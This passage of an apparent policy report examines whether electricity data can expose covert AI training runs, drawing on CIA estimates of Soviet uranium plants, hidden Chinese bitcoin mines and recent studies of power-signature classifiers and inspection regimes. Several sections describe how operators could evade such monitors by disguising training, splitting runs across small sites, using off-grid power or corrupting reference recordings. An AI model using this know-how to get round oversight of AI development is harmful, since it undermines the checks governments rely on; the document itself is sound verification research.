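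The smaller dip of an ordinary iteration, perhaps 20 MW, would still change the frequency by 0.8 Hz per second, and could recur a second later. Because a new swing can arrive before the turbines have recovered from the last, the paper adds up the effects of successive swings, then calculates how large a swing the operator can safely allow.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated an islanded site powered only by gas turbines and found that the turbines' output mirrored the training load. It compared eight turbines, just enough to meet peak demand, with ten. By the formula above, the two extra turbines would reduce the frequency change from a given swing in load by only a fifth.

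Batteries are more effective because they respond within milliseconds. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) describes a detailed simulation in which "grid-forming" batteries, whose electronics set the local voltage and frequency, reduced frequency swings and sped up recovery from faults. Meta's 350 MW plant in Bowling Green will have 176 Tesla Megapacks that can deliver 339 MW, nearly as much power as the generators, for two hours. A planned site in Utah will have 1.1 GWh of grid-forming batteries.

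Operators have already had equipment problems. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* cites reports of cracked turbines at small sites in Britain and at xAI's Memphis campus, and of trouble with Abilene's backup turbines. A data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on diesel generators for almost 24 hours after its gas plant failed. According to Latitude Media, power swings and a lack of skilled maintenance staff often contribute to such failures, but the cause in each case is unclear from the reports.

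### Where the evidence goes

Adding gas turbines to a grid-connected site in the United States, as at Abilene, generally makes the site more visible to the public. The turbines require an air permit that anyone can look up. ERCOT and the utilities already keep data on individual sites confidential, so a lower meter reading hides little that outsiders could have seen. A government with access to the meter would lose some information about consumption, but it could recover most of that from the permit and the gas bills.

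Islanding hides more, because the utility has no meter data for the site and grid sensors can't record its power swings. No public record of the swings exists elsewhere. An analyst can still estimate the site's size from its gas supply, permits and cooling equipment, but these give little evidence about whether it is training a model. For that, an inspector would need access to the site's own generator or battery controls, where the swings would still be visible. The developer also has to pay for spare turbines and batteries, which an analyst can count in a satellite image.

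A cluster built beside an existing nuclear, coal or hydroelectric plant needs no new fuel supply and may need no new generators. It therefore adds the least public evidence, although the plant's owner and the grid operator would know that the plant was delivering less power to the grid. Diverting power from a factory that has always had its own plant can avoid even that drop. This matters most where one government controls the factory, the power plant and the official records, because an outside observer would have to rely on imagery, equipment purchases and production data.

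The company behind a power plant can stay hidden even when the plant itself is public. Texas approved 7.65 GW of gas generation for a site called GW Ranch. The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy’s AI Power Campus* (2026) reported the approval on February 1 under the name of the developer, Pacifico Energy. In August, Cleanview identified Amazon as the company behind the site.

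On-site power conceals small sites best. A 50 MW gas plant burns about 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, which a large factory might also use. With emission controls as good as those planned for Southaven, it would emit about 18 tons of NOx a year, far below a 100-ton permit threshold and about one-fiftieth of what TROPOMI could detect in ideal conditions. The plant could power about 20,000 GB300s and their cooling, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly five months.

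## Earlier searches for hidden power users, from Soviet uranium plants to Chinese bitcoin mines

Governments used electricity to study hidden facilities decades before AI clusters existed. In the 1950s, the CIA used the power supply of the Urals to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. More recently, several countries have searched for illegal bitcoin mines, which, like AI clusters, are large rooms of computers that use a lot of power.

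### From a magazine photograph to a map of the grid

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. In the 1950s the main way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium in gas form through a long series of porous barriers. Uranium-235 is lighter, so it passes through slightly more easily. The pumps use enormous amounts of power, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes.

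*The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's 1967 article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes two ways the agency tried to estimate that power. Its economic analysts estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what ordinary users would need. Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for Boston's electric company, traced the lines that led to each atomic site. Subtraction can be very inaccurate for a large region. A later CIA report, based on satellite photographs, put generating capacity in the Urals area at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that total would be 325 MW, more than twice Reeves's eventual estimate for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym.

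In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. It showed the control room for the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), with a diagram of power stations, substations and lines on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off part of the board. Reeves worked out what it showed in several steps:

1. He recognized the Kama hydroelectric station from the way its lines connected, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.
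2. He followed those lines. Soviet publications reported that two of them ran to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. This identified several more panels and showed that south was on the right.
3. He counted generators. British visitors had seen eight at one power station and five at another, and the panels for those stations had eight and five dots.
4. He measured distances. A Soviet book gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. On the map, 102 miles ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant.
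5. He studied photographs from reconnaissance balloons, which showed power lines as cuttings through the forest. The line from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the nearest industrial city, so Lowenhaupt concluded that the power station there served only atomic sites.

The work took about eight months. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

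Verkh Neyvinsk, now the closed city of Novouralsk, had three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines. Power that arrives at a point on the grid has to be used there or leave again, so

power used = power arriving − power leaving.

Reeves estimated these flows from the nearby generators and the lines that connected them. In April 1959 he put the plant's consumption at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, which was about half of what the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge used. He estimated Kyshtym's consumption at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%.

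That July, a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. The substations largely matched what Reeves had deduced, and analysts concluded from the images that his estimate was about 10% too high. Their figure of roughly 900 MW was also an estimate, because an aerial photograph can't show how much current a line carries.

The CIA already knew or suspected where the atomic sites were, so Reeves was estimating their power use rather than searching for them. He also could not tell from a site's electricity use what it did. He estimated that a third complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, used up to 100 MW, but its purpose, making and storing nuclear weapons, became known only later.

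### From megawatts to uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far a plant separates its isotopes. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500 kWh per SWU for gaseous diffusion. A plant that drew 910 MW all year would use 8 billion kWh, so its output would be

8 billion kWh ÷ 2,500 kWh per SWU = 3.2 million SWU a year.

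The real figure was much lower. In *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, Podvig (2011) uses Russian sources that became available later to estimate the plant's capacity at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962, after an upgrade. The calculation therefore overstates the plant's capacity by a factor of about two to four. The most likely reason is that early Soviet machines used much more electricity per SWU than 2,500 kWh. However, some of the power may have gone to other users, and Podvig's figures are also estimates.

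According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the power used by Soviet diffusion plants, but considered its estimates of their efficiency and output very uncertain. Analysts of AI clusters face a similar problem, since the same electricity can support three times as much training on one chip and number format as on another.

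The CIA's national totals were more accurate, at least for past production. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes a US intelligence estimate that put Soviet production by mid-1961 at the equivalent of 76 tons of weapon-grade uranium-235. If capacity grew steadily between the dates Podvig gives, the plants could have made about 60 tons by then. The same estimate projected 285 tons by mid-1966, while Podvig's capacities allow only about 180. The projection must have assumed that the plants would expand faster or run more efficiently than they did.

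### Centrifuges remove most of the power signature

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per SWU, a fiftieth of what diffusion used, and every enrichment plant operating today uses them.

In 1957 the Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, the site whose power Reeves was estimating, but it provided less than 0.2% of the site's capacity. A full-scale plant followed in the mid-1960s. Bukharin writes that it was complete by 1964, while Podvig writes that it opened in three phases from 1964 to 1966. It added about 0.72 million SWU a year, or 40%, to the site's capacity. New diffusion equipment would have needed about 200 MW to add that much, while centrifuges with modern efficiency would need only 4 MW. The first Soviet centrifuges were probably less efficient, but even ten times as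 much power would have been well within Reeves's margin of error of 150 MW.

US intelligence missed the switch to centrifuges. In a 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, analysts judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. Soviet officials had kept their interest in centrifuges secret even after Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet machines, went home and patented the design in the West. They considered this plagiarism but did not object, because an objection would have revealed that interest.

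| Novouralsk | 1959 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
| Capacity, SWU a year | 0.9–1.8 million | 11.9 million |
| Power | About 900 MW | About 70 MW, at 50 kWh per SWU |

An analyst who still assumed in 1993 that the uranium was enriched by diffusion would have inferred a capacity of about 0.25 million SWU from 70 MW of power use, an underestimate by a factor of almost 50.

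Centrifuges also made small plants practical. Levin, Batch and Von Halle (1960) estimated in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, an Oak Ridge study for the US government, that a plant making 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would need only 1 to 3 MW. At the roughly 210 SWU per kilogram that Podvig's figures imply, that is 800 to 2,500 kWh per SWU. The less efficient of the two designs they considered was therefore no more efficient than diffusion, but they still expected such a plant to be hard to detect. Its small size would hide it, even before centrifuges became very efficient. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the properties of centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect.

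### Do more efficient chips have the same effect?

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a fifty-fold improvement, like the one from diffusion to centrifuges, would take almost 12 years.

So far, developers have used the gains to train larger models, and their electricity use has kept rising. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025. More power and better chips explain part of the growth in compute, and longer training runs and more compact number formats probably account for much of the rest.

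At the largest AI data centers, computing capacity has grown faster than efficiency, so power use has risen. The record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Together, these rates imply that efficiency has improved by about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for chips. At Novouralsk, efficiency improved faster than output grew, so the plant's power use fell. Epoch AI expects the largest AI training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

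The comparison with centrifuges works better for a training run of a fixed size. A weapon needs a roughly constant amount of uranium, so better enrichment technology made each weapon's worth easier to hide. Similarly, if chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed for a given run halves about every two years. A 90-day run that takes 130 MW on H100s would need about 24 MW with chips five years newer and 4.5 MW with chips ten years newer. The comparison is weaker for a developer who wants to stay at the frontier, because rivals' runs are also growing.

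The amount of compute a developer gets from a given amount of power could change suddenly if someone built a chip that was 50 times as efficient. If only one developer had it, outsiders might keep using the old conversion, as US analysts did with enrichment in 1964, and underestimate that developer's training runs by a factor of 50.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make repeated guesses for a chance to add the next block of transactions to the currency's ledger, which earns them new bitcoins. The number of guesses they make per second is the hashrate. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

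China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75% in September 2019 to 46% by April 2021, Caixin Global (2021) reported. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021 and banned mining in June. The University of Cambridge publishes the most widely used data on where miners are. In those data, China's hashrate was effectively zero in July and August but more than a fifth of the world total in September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

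To convert hashrate to power, an analyst has to know how much energy the machines use per guess. One EH/s is a million terahashes (TH) per second, so

power in MW = hashrate in EH/s × joules per TH.

The most efficient machines of 2021 used about 30 joules per TH, while older ones still in use needed around 100. Kazakhstan, where many Chinese miners had moved, provides a check on the average efficiency. Its energy ministry estimated in late 2021 that registered and unregistered miners used up to 1,800 MW. The Cambridge data put the country's hashrate at 27.3 EH/s in October, so its miners used about 66 joules per TH. The table applies the 66-joule figure to China, with the range for 30 to 100 joules in brackets.

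| | World hashrate | China's recorded share | China's estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 121 EH/s | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 137 EH/s | 22.3% | 2.0 GW (0.9–3.0) |
| January 2022 | 188 EH/s | 21.1% | 2.6 GW (1.2–4.0) |

In January 2022, China's covert bitcoin mines were recorded as using about as much power as two or three of the largest AI data centers of late 2026.

### Disguised internet addresses

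Both the fall to zero and the sudden return are somewhat misleading. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares out the rewards. Each pool can see the internet addresses its members connect from. The Cambridge researchers used location data from four pools to estimate each country's share of the world total.

A miner can hide its location with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy service, which routes its traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the pool receives only that computer's address. The effect appears in the data for Germany and Ireland, which had recorded shares of 3.06% and 1.97% although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. Together these shares are 5% of the world total, or about 600 MW at 66 joules per TH, and that mining almost certainly took place elsewhere.

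The researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in China within a month. They think it more likely that many never stopped mining, but used foreign proxies right after the ban and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. They had a reason to switch because a distant proxy delays their results, which costs them some income.

The Cambridge figures support this explanation. Between August and September, the world total rose by 16 EH/s while China's recorded hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s, so the recorded total for all other countries fell by about 14.5 EH/s, even though mining outside China was growing quickly. Some machines may have moved back to China, but it is hard to see why so many would return to a country that had just banned mining. Nearly half of China's apparent recovery, or about 1 GW, was probably mining that the August data had attributed to other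 countries.

Still, much of China's mining did stop for a while. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how often miners add blocks, so a drop is hard to disguise. The hashrate initially fell by 38%, according to the BBC's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*. Most likely, the ban shut down most Chinese mines in June, a minority kept running, and others restarted over the following months.

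Mining in China has continued since. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that the country had 14% of the world's hashrate. The network's total hashrate was almost six times its January 2022 level. Even if its machines were three times as efficient, Chinese miners would still draw about 3 GW.

### How authorities have found illegal mines

Many illegal miners steal electricity by bypassing the meter. The utility then delivers more power to an area than it bills for, and can narrow down the source by comparing the local substation's meter with its customers' meters. Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, uses this method. It counted 13,827 premises where miners had stolen power between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). At about 0.45 ringgit per kWh, the stolen power averaged roughly 200 MW over the period.

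A bitcoin mine also gives off heat. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands flew a drone with a thermal camera over an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm. The heat led them instead to about 100 mining computers running on stolen electricity.

Chinese authorities also searched internet traffic. In late 2021 the communications regulator in Jiangsu province identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, which together used 260,000 kWh a day, or about 11 MW. In Kazakhstan the first clue was national demand, which grew by about 8% in 2021 instead of the usual 1–2%. The energy ministry estimated that unregistered mining used up to 1,200 MW, and in early 2022 it reported finding 13 illegal mines.

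| Case | Main clue | What authorities found | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, China, 2018 | Abnormal electricity use | 600 machines | 0.8 MW |
| West Midlands, 2021 | Heat | About 100 machines | 0.1 MW |
| Jiangsu, China, 2021 | Internet traffic | 4,502 addresses | 11 MW in total, 2.4 kW per address |
| Kazakhstan, 2022 | Rising demand, then inspections | 13 mines | 202 MW in total, 16 MW per mine |
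| Malaysia, 2020–25 | Stolen power | 13,827 premises | 200 MW in total, at least 15 kW each |

Utilities and police can find mines far smaller than any training cluster, but these cases don't show what fraction of mines they find. The 202 MW found in Kazakhstan was a sixth of the ministry's estimate for unregistered mining, and the 11 MW found in Jiangsu was tiny compared with the gigawatts in the Cambridge data. Many of the miners were also caught because they stole power, and a miner who paid for it would have left no gap between the power the utility delivered and the power it billed.

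### Why gigawatts of mining could stay hidden

China used an average of about 950 GW in 2021, so 2.6 GW of mining was less than 0.3%, too little to stand out in national statistics. Divided among 2,600 sites, it would be 1 MW each, about what a small factory uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance names off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as two of the main ways miners avoided the authorities. Some local officials may not have searched very hard, especially where mines bought surplus power.

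Bitcoin miners can split their machines among any number of buildings with ordinary internet connections and lose almost no output, because the machines work independently. If the police find one building, the others keep running.

Finding at least one hidden site is much more likely than finding them all. If each site has a 5% chance of discovery in a year, independent of the others, the chance that all n sites stay hidden is 0.95ⁿ. For 260 sites of 10 MW, that is less than one in 500,000. But on average 95% of the capacity would stay hidden that year, which is enough for the mining industry to continue. Mining's persistence in China is therefore poor evidence that any particular large site could stay hidden.

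A gigawatt training cluster on one site has none of these advantages. It needs its own high-voltage lines or a large power plant, and anyone who finds the site has found the whole cluster. AI computing is also much more concentrated than mining was in China after the ban. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

The search would also be harder for a foreign government than for the authorities in these cases. Malaysia's utility could compare its own meters and Kazakhstan could send inspectors, but a foreign government would be closer to Reeves's position. Satellite images would show the power lines and substations of a gigawatt site, but a 1 MW site in an industrial district might look like any other building.

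Splitting a training run among small sites would make it more like the hidden bitcoin mines. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 68 MW of GB300s to finish in 90 days. Seven 10 MW sites could hold them, each smaller than the average mine that Kazakhstan found. But unlike mines, the sites would have to exchange results throughout the run, so the developer would need a loosely synchronized method like DiLoCo. Each site would also contain several thousand expensive chips, which are much harder to buy unnoticed than mining machines.

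With the same 5% chance of discovery per site, seven sites would have a 70% chance of all staying hidden for a year, while 100 sites sharing a gigawatt would have about a 0.6% chance. A miner could accept those odds, because losing one site costs only that site's income. They would be too risky for an AI developer trying to keep a whole training run secret, because its sites would be in constant contact and finding one could lead investigators to the rest.

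## Proposals to use electricity data to verify AI agreements

If governments agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want to check that the others were complying. Electricity data could help them find data centers that a country has kept secret and check what the declared ones do. Finding secret sites requires data that covers the whole country, though it can be coarse, while checking a declared site requires detailed measurements from one building, which inspectors can get only if the country lets them in.

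### Three proposals

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues list ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. They class energy monitoring as a "national technical means", an arms-control term for a method that a country can use without the other side's consent. An intelligence agency would obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate a site's computation from its energy use. They think such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

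Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on breaking the agreement. They want checks strong enough to make a secret training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. They describe three uses of electricity data:

- **Power grid analysis.** Intelligence agencies look for large unexplained loads on the grid and for off-grid power plants.
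- **Power accounting.** Inspectors calculate how much power a site's declared chips should draw and compare it with the actual draw. A surplus suggests undeclared chips.
- **Power signatures.** Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record their power draw. Later they check only that the draw still matches the recording.

They rate signatures as highly feasible, with less than two years of development needed. Power accounting is harder at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and other computing. Even at a site with only one type of chip, small errors matter. If a country declares 100,000 H100s, inspectors would expect a draw of about 130 MW. A 5% error in that figure is 6.5 MW, enough to run another 5,000 chips.

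*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. One layer uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The operator would declare all its large computing jobs, and a small cluster that both sides trust would rerun samples to check that the declarations were accurate. Inspectors would then use the sensor readings to estimate the site's total computing and check that the declared jobs accounted for it. A large gap could indicate an undeclared training run.

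The other layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and classifying jobs by power draw as supplements, because neither can complete any of the checks alone. They also argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, since a country that can't misuse a declared site will build a secret one.

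| Study | Electricity measurement | Who measures, and with what access | Authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Energy use of suspected sites | Foreign intelligence agencies, without consent | May catch only large violations |
| Scher and Thiergart | Grid loads, total site power, signatures of permitted work | Intelligence agencies for the grid; inspectors with site access, and temporary code access for signatures | Signatures feasible within two years; tracking chips more reliable than searching for sites |
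| Baker and colleagues | Power and other physical signals from chips or racks | Inspectors with sensors inside declared sites | Plausible, but open to circumvention until research advances |

The two later studies rely less on grid data and more on meters near the chips, which give better evidence but require much more cooperation. Baker and colleagues say that precise results might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

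### Recognizing training on a single chip

Researchers have since tested whether power draw can reveal training, mostly on single chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in groups of up to eight. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate, recognizing 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways. The classifier caught most disguises it hadn't seen before, but only 43% of runs using the hardest one. An operator who controls the chips' software could also falsify the readings, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant chips or their own sensors.

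For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. They also tested four ways to disguise training. The classifier still caught at least 99% of training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

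Both classifiers learned from examples of training, but a monitor that uses signatures needs recordings only of permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a monitor on one H200 with a small language model. Of the 23.4 hours of recordings, the test used those from a single day. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between periods of inference that day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

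The weak point is the reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, the monitor missed all hidden training of one kind when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing during the recording. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors access to the code for this reason, but they doubt that inspectors could be sure they were seeing the real code.

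One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate, a monitor on each of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour in total. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would coincide.

### From one chip to a whole building

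A single meter on a building's supply would be far cheaper than a sensor on every chip, but it would record only the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers that measured chips, servers and rows of racks. In that study, the synchronized peaks of training left only about 3% of the power budget unused, compared with about 21% for inference. The difference between training and inference therefore doesn't disappear as soon as many chips share a supply.

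For whole buildings, the main evidence is a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. Their detector, which tracks the rhythm of training as it drifts, caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter is much too slow, but a PMU at the site's grid connection would be fast enough.

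They also simulated eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the computation needed for an equally good model by 93%, which would be very expensive for a company. But Scher and Thiergart are concerned with states, which they want to delay a hundredfold, and nearly doubling the computation is a weak deterrent by comparison.

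The detector may also perform worse in real buildings than in the simulation. It looks for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the training logs that Parshall examined imply iterations of 10 to 16 seconds, so it would miss the main rhythm of such jobs unless inspectors also searched for slower rhythms. Some permitted work, such as running a model on large batches of stored questions, can also have a regular rhythm. If batteries smooth the load, the meter may record no rhythm. Inspectors could then measure between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which would charge and discharge in time with the training. Both options require access inside the site.

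The single-chip results are good evidence that training has a recognizable power signature, but they don't establish the same accuracy for a whole building, which researchers would need to measure directly.

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show how much training had taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computation could escape a check on total energy. In the worst case, this amount exceeded the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. With the strictest extra checks, including reruns of the declared work, it fell to about 6% of that capacity.

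### A foreign government without utility records

All the experiments assume access to the chips or to a meter at the site. A foreign government acting alone has neither, and it can't inspect the utility's records. A sensor plugged into a wall outlet in the country being monitored could still detect the sudden loss of a very large load by measuring the grid's frequency, but it couldn't identify which site caused it.

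Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. A 1 GW cluster would have added less than 0.1% to China's electricity use in 2025, so national statistics would not reveal it, just as they did not reveal bitcoin mining. China's grid companies are state-owned, and a foreign government can't expect them to hand over a customer's meter data.

Public sources do show where to look first. In 2022, China named eight national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Companies and local governments often publicize their projects but tend to give computing capacity, not power. In 2024, for example, the state-owned phone company China Mobile opened a data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with about 20,000 AI chips and an announced capacity of 6.7 × 10^18 operations per second. At roughly 1 kW per chip, including its share of the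 server's power, the servers would draw about 20 MW.

Tenders and investment approvals can reveal larger plans. In July 2025, Bloomberg used such documents to identify plans for more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips in western China, most of them at one compound in Xinjiang. At SemiAnalysis' power figure for an H100, the 115,000 chips would draw about 160 MW. US export controls barred the sale of these chips to China at the time. Like requests in ERCOT's queue, the documents showed what developers wanted to build, but they didn't prove that the companies could get the chips.

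Satellite images can show whether a planned site exists and roughly how large it is, but they show almost nothing about training. A secret site would also have no public tender, so an observer would start with less information than the CIA had in the Urals.

Grid data stolen by intelligence agencies could help verify AI agreements. Hourly readings from a substation would show a new and unusually steady load, and readings from a phasor measurement unit (PMU) might show the repeated swings in power use caused by training. Few countries have intelligence agencies capable of stealing this data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the others could rely on rivals such as the United States and China to watch each other.

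### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if a government screens many sites and very few of them are hiding anything. Scher and Thiergart cite an outdated 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 large data centers run by major cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, although it doesn't define them by power. A plausible guess for late 2026 is 1,500 data centers above 10 MW.

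Many factories and mines use as much electricity as large data centers. Industry takes about 40% of the world's electricity, or roughly 1,250 GW on average. If a third of that goes to sites averaging 50 MW, there would be 8,000 to 9,000 such sites. Adding the data centers brings the total to about 10,000 large loads.

Suppose that 10 of these are secret training clusters, and that the government has already crossed off every site that openly trains AI models. If it could test all the others with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would detect about 10 secret clusters and wrongly flag 306 other sites. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged site is a secret cluster:

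odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

= (10 / 9,990) × (0.989 / 0.0306) ≈ 1 to 31.

Only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. An actual search would probably do worse, because this classifier needs readings from inside the chips.

Satellite images could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose analysts who look for cooling equipment recognize 90% of data centers and mistake 5% of factories and mines for data centers. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the power test, they would clear nearly all the factories but few of the ordinary data centers, which have cooling equipment too. The government would need evidence about the chips, such as customs records, to tell ordinary data centers from AI clusters. The last row of the table assumes that such records correctly flag 90% of the secret clusters and wrongly flag 5% of the other sites.

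| Evidence | Secret clusters flagged | Other data centers flagged | Factories and mines flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power test | 10 | 46 | 260 | 3% |
| Power test and images | 9 | 41 | 13 | 14% |
| Power test, images and chip records | 8 | 2 | 1 | 75% |

If the images had also wrongly flagged only 5% of ordinary data centers, 37% of the sites flagged by both sources would have been real clusters, instead of 14%. A second source helps most when it rules out the sites that the first one wrongly flags. Each extra requirement also excludes some real clusters, two of the ten in this example.

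The number of flagged sites matters because inspections are scarce. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting 316 flagged sites would take more than 17 years, and inspecting 11 would take less than one year.

Monitoring for longer also reduces false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the five-minute test of Kimpson and colleagues would raise about 29,000 false alarms a day across 10,000 sites. Their day-long test raised three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, which would mean about 15 a day across 10,000 sites. However, the day-long test needs a fast meter at every site, and the simulation didn't include steelworks or other factories whose power use has its own rhythms.

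### Objections and replies

**Small reactors.** A state could use small reactors to power a secret cluster without the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kW per chip, 100 MW would run about 47,000 GB300s, which in 90 days could do about one and a half times the computation of Grok 4's training run. The reactor and chips would have to release roughly 300 MW of heat, and few countries can build such reactors, but Scher and Thiergart still consider the plan feasible for a state. They would concentrate on tracking the chips, since a cluster needs them whatever its source of power and fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips.

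**Rising efficiency.** The power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as chips and training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, the power needed falls by a factor of about four a year. A model that takes 130 MW to train today would then take about 7 MW in two years, too little to appear among the 10,000 sites in the example above. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent such training indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare before others can build equivalent ones.

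**Dispersed sites.** A state could also divide a training run among many small data centers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state would accept a 30% increase in cost to avoid detection. Lowering the search threshold from 10 MW to 5 MW would include these sites, but it would also include many ordinary ones and cause more false alarms. They believe that searching for secret data centers may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that tracking chips is more reliable. Whistleblowers could also help, because 20 sites need more staff than one.

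Companies and governments may refuse to share detailed power data because it could expose their work. The concern is reasonable, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even users' text, as Gargiulo and Kulp note. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing sensitive data on computers that both sides have inspected and that release only a short result, such as whether the site complied. Inspectors could also collect less data. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated takes as few as two readings a second for an entire site, while Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor takes ten million a second for one chip. The slower meter would expose far less, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real building.
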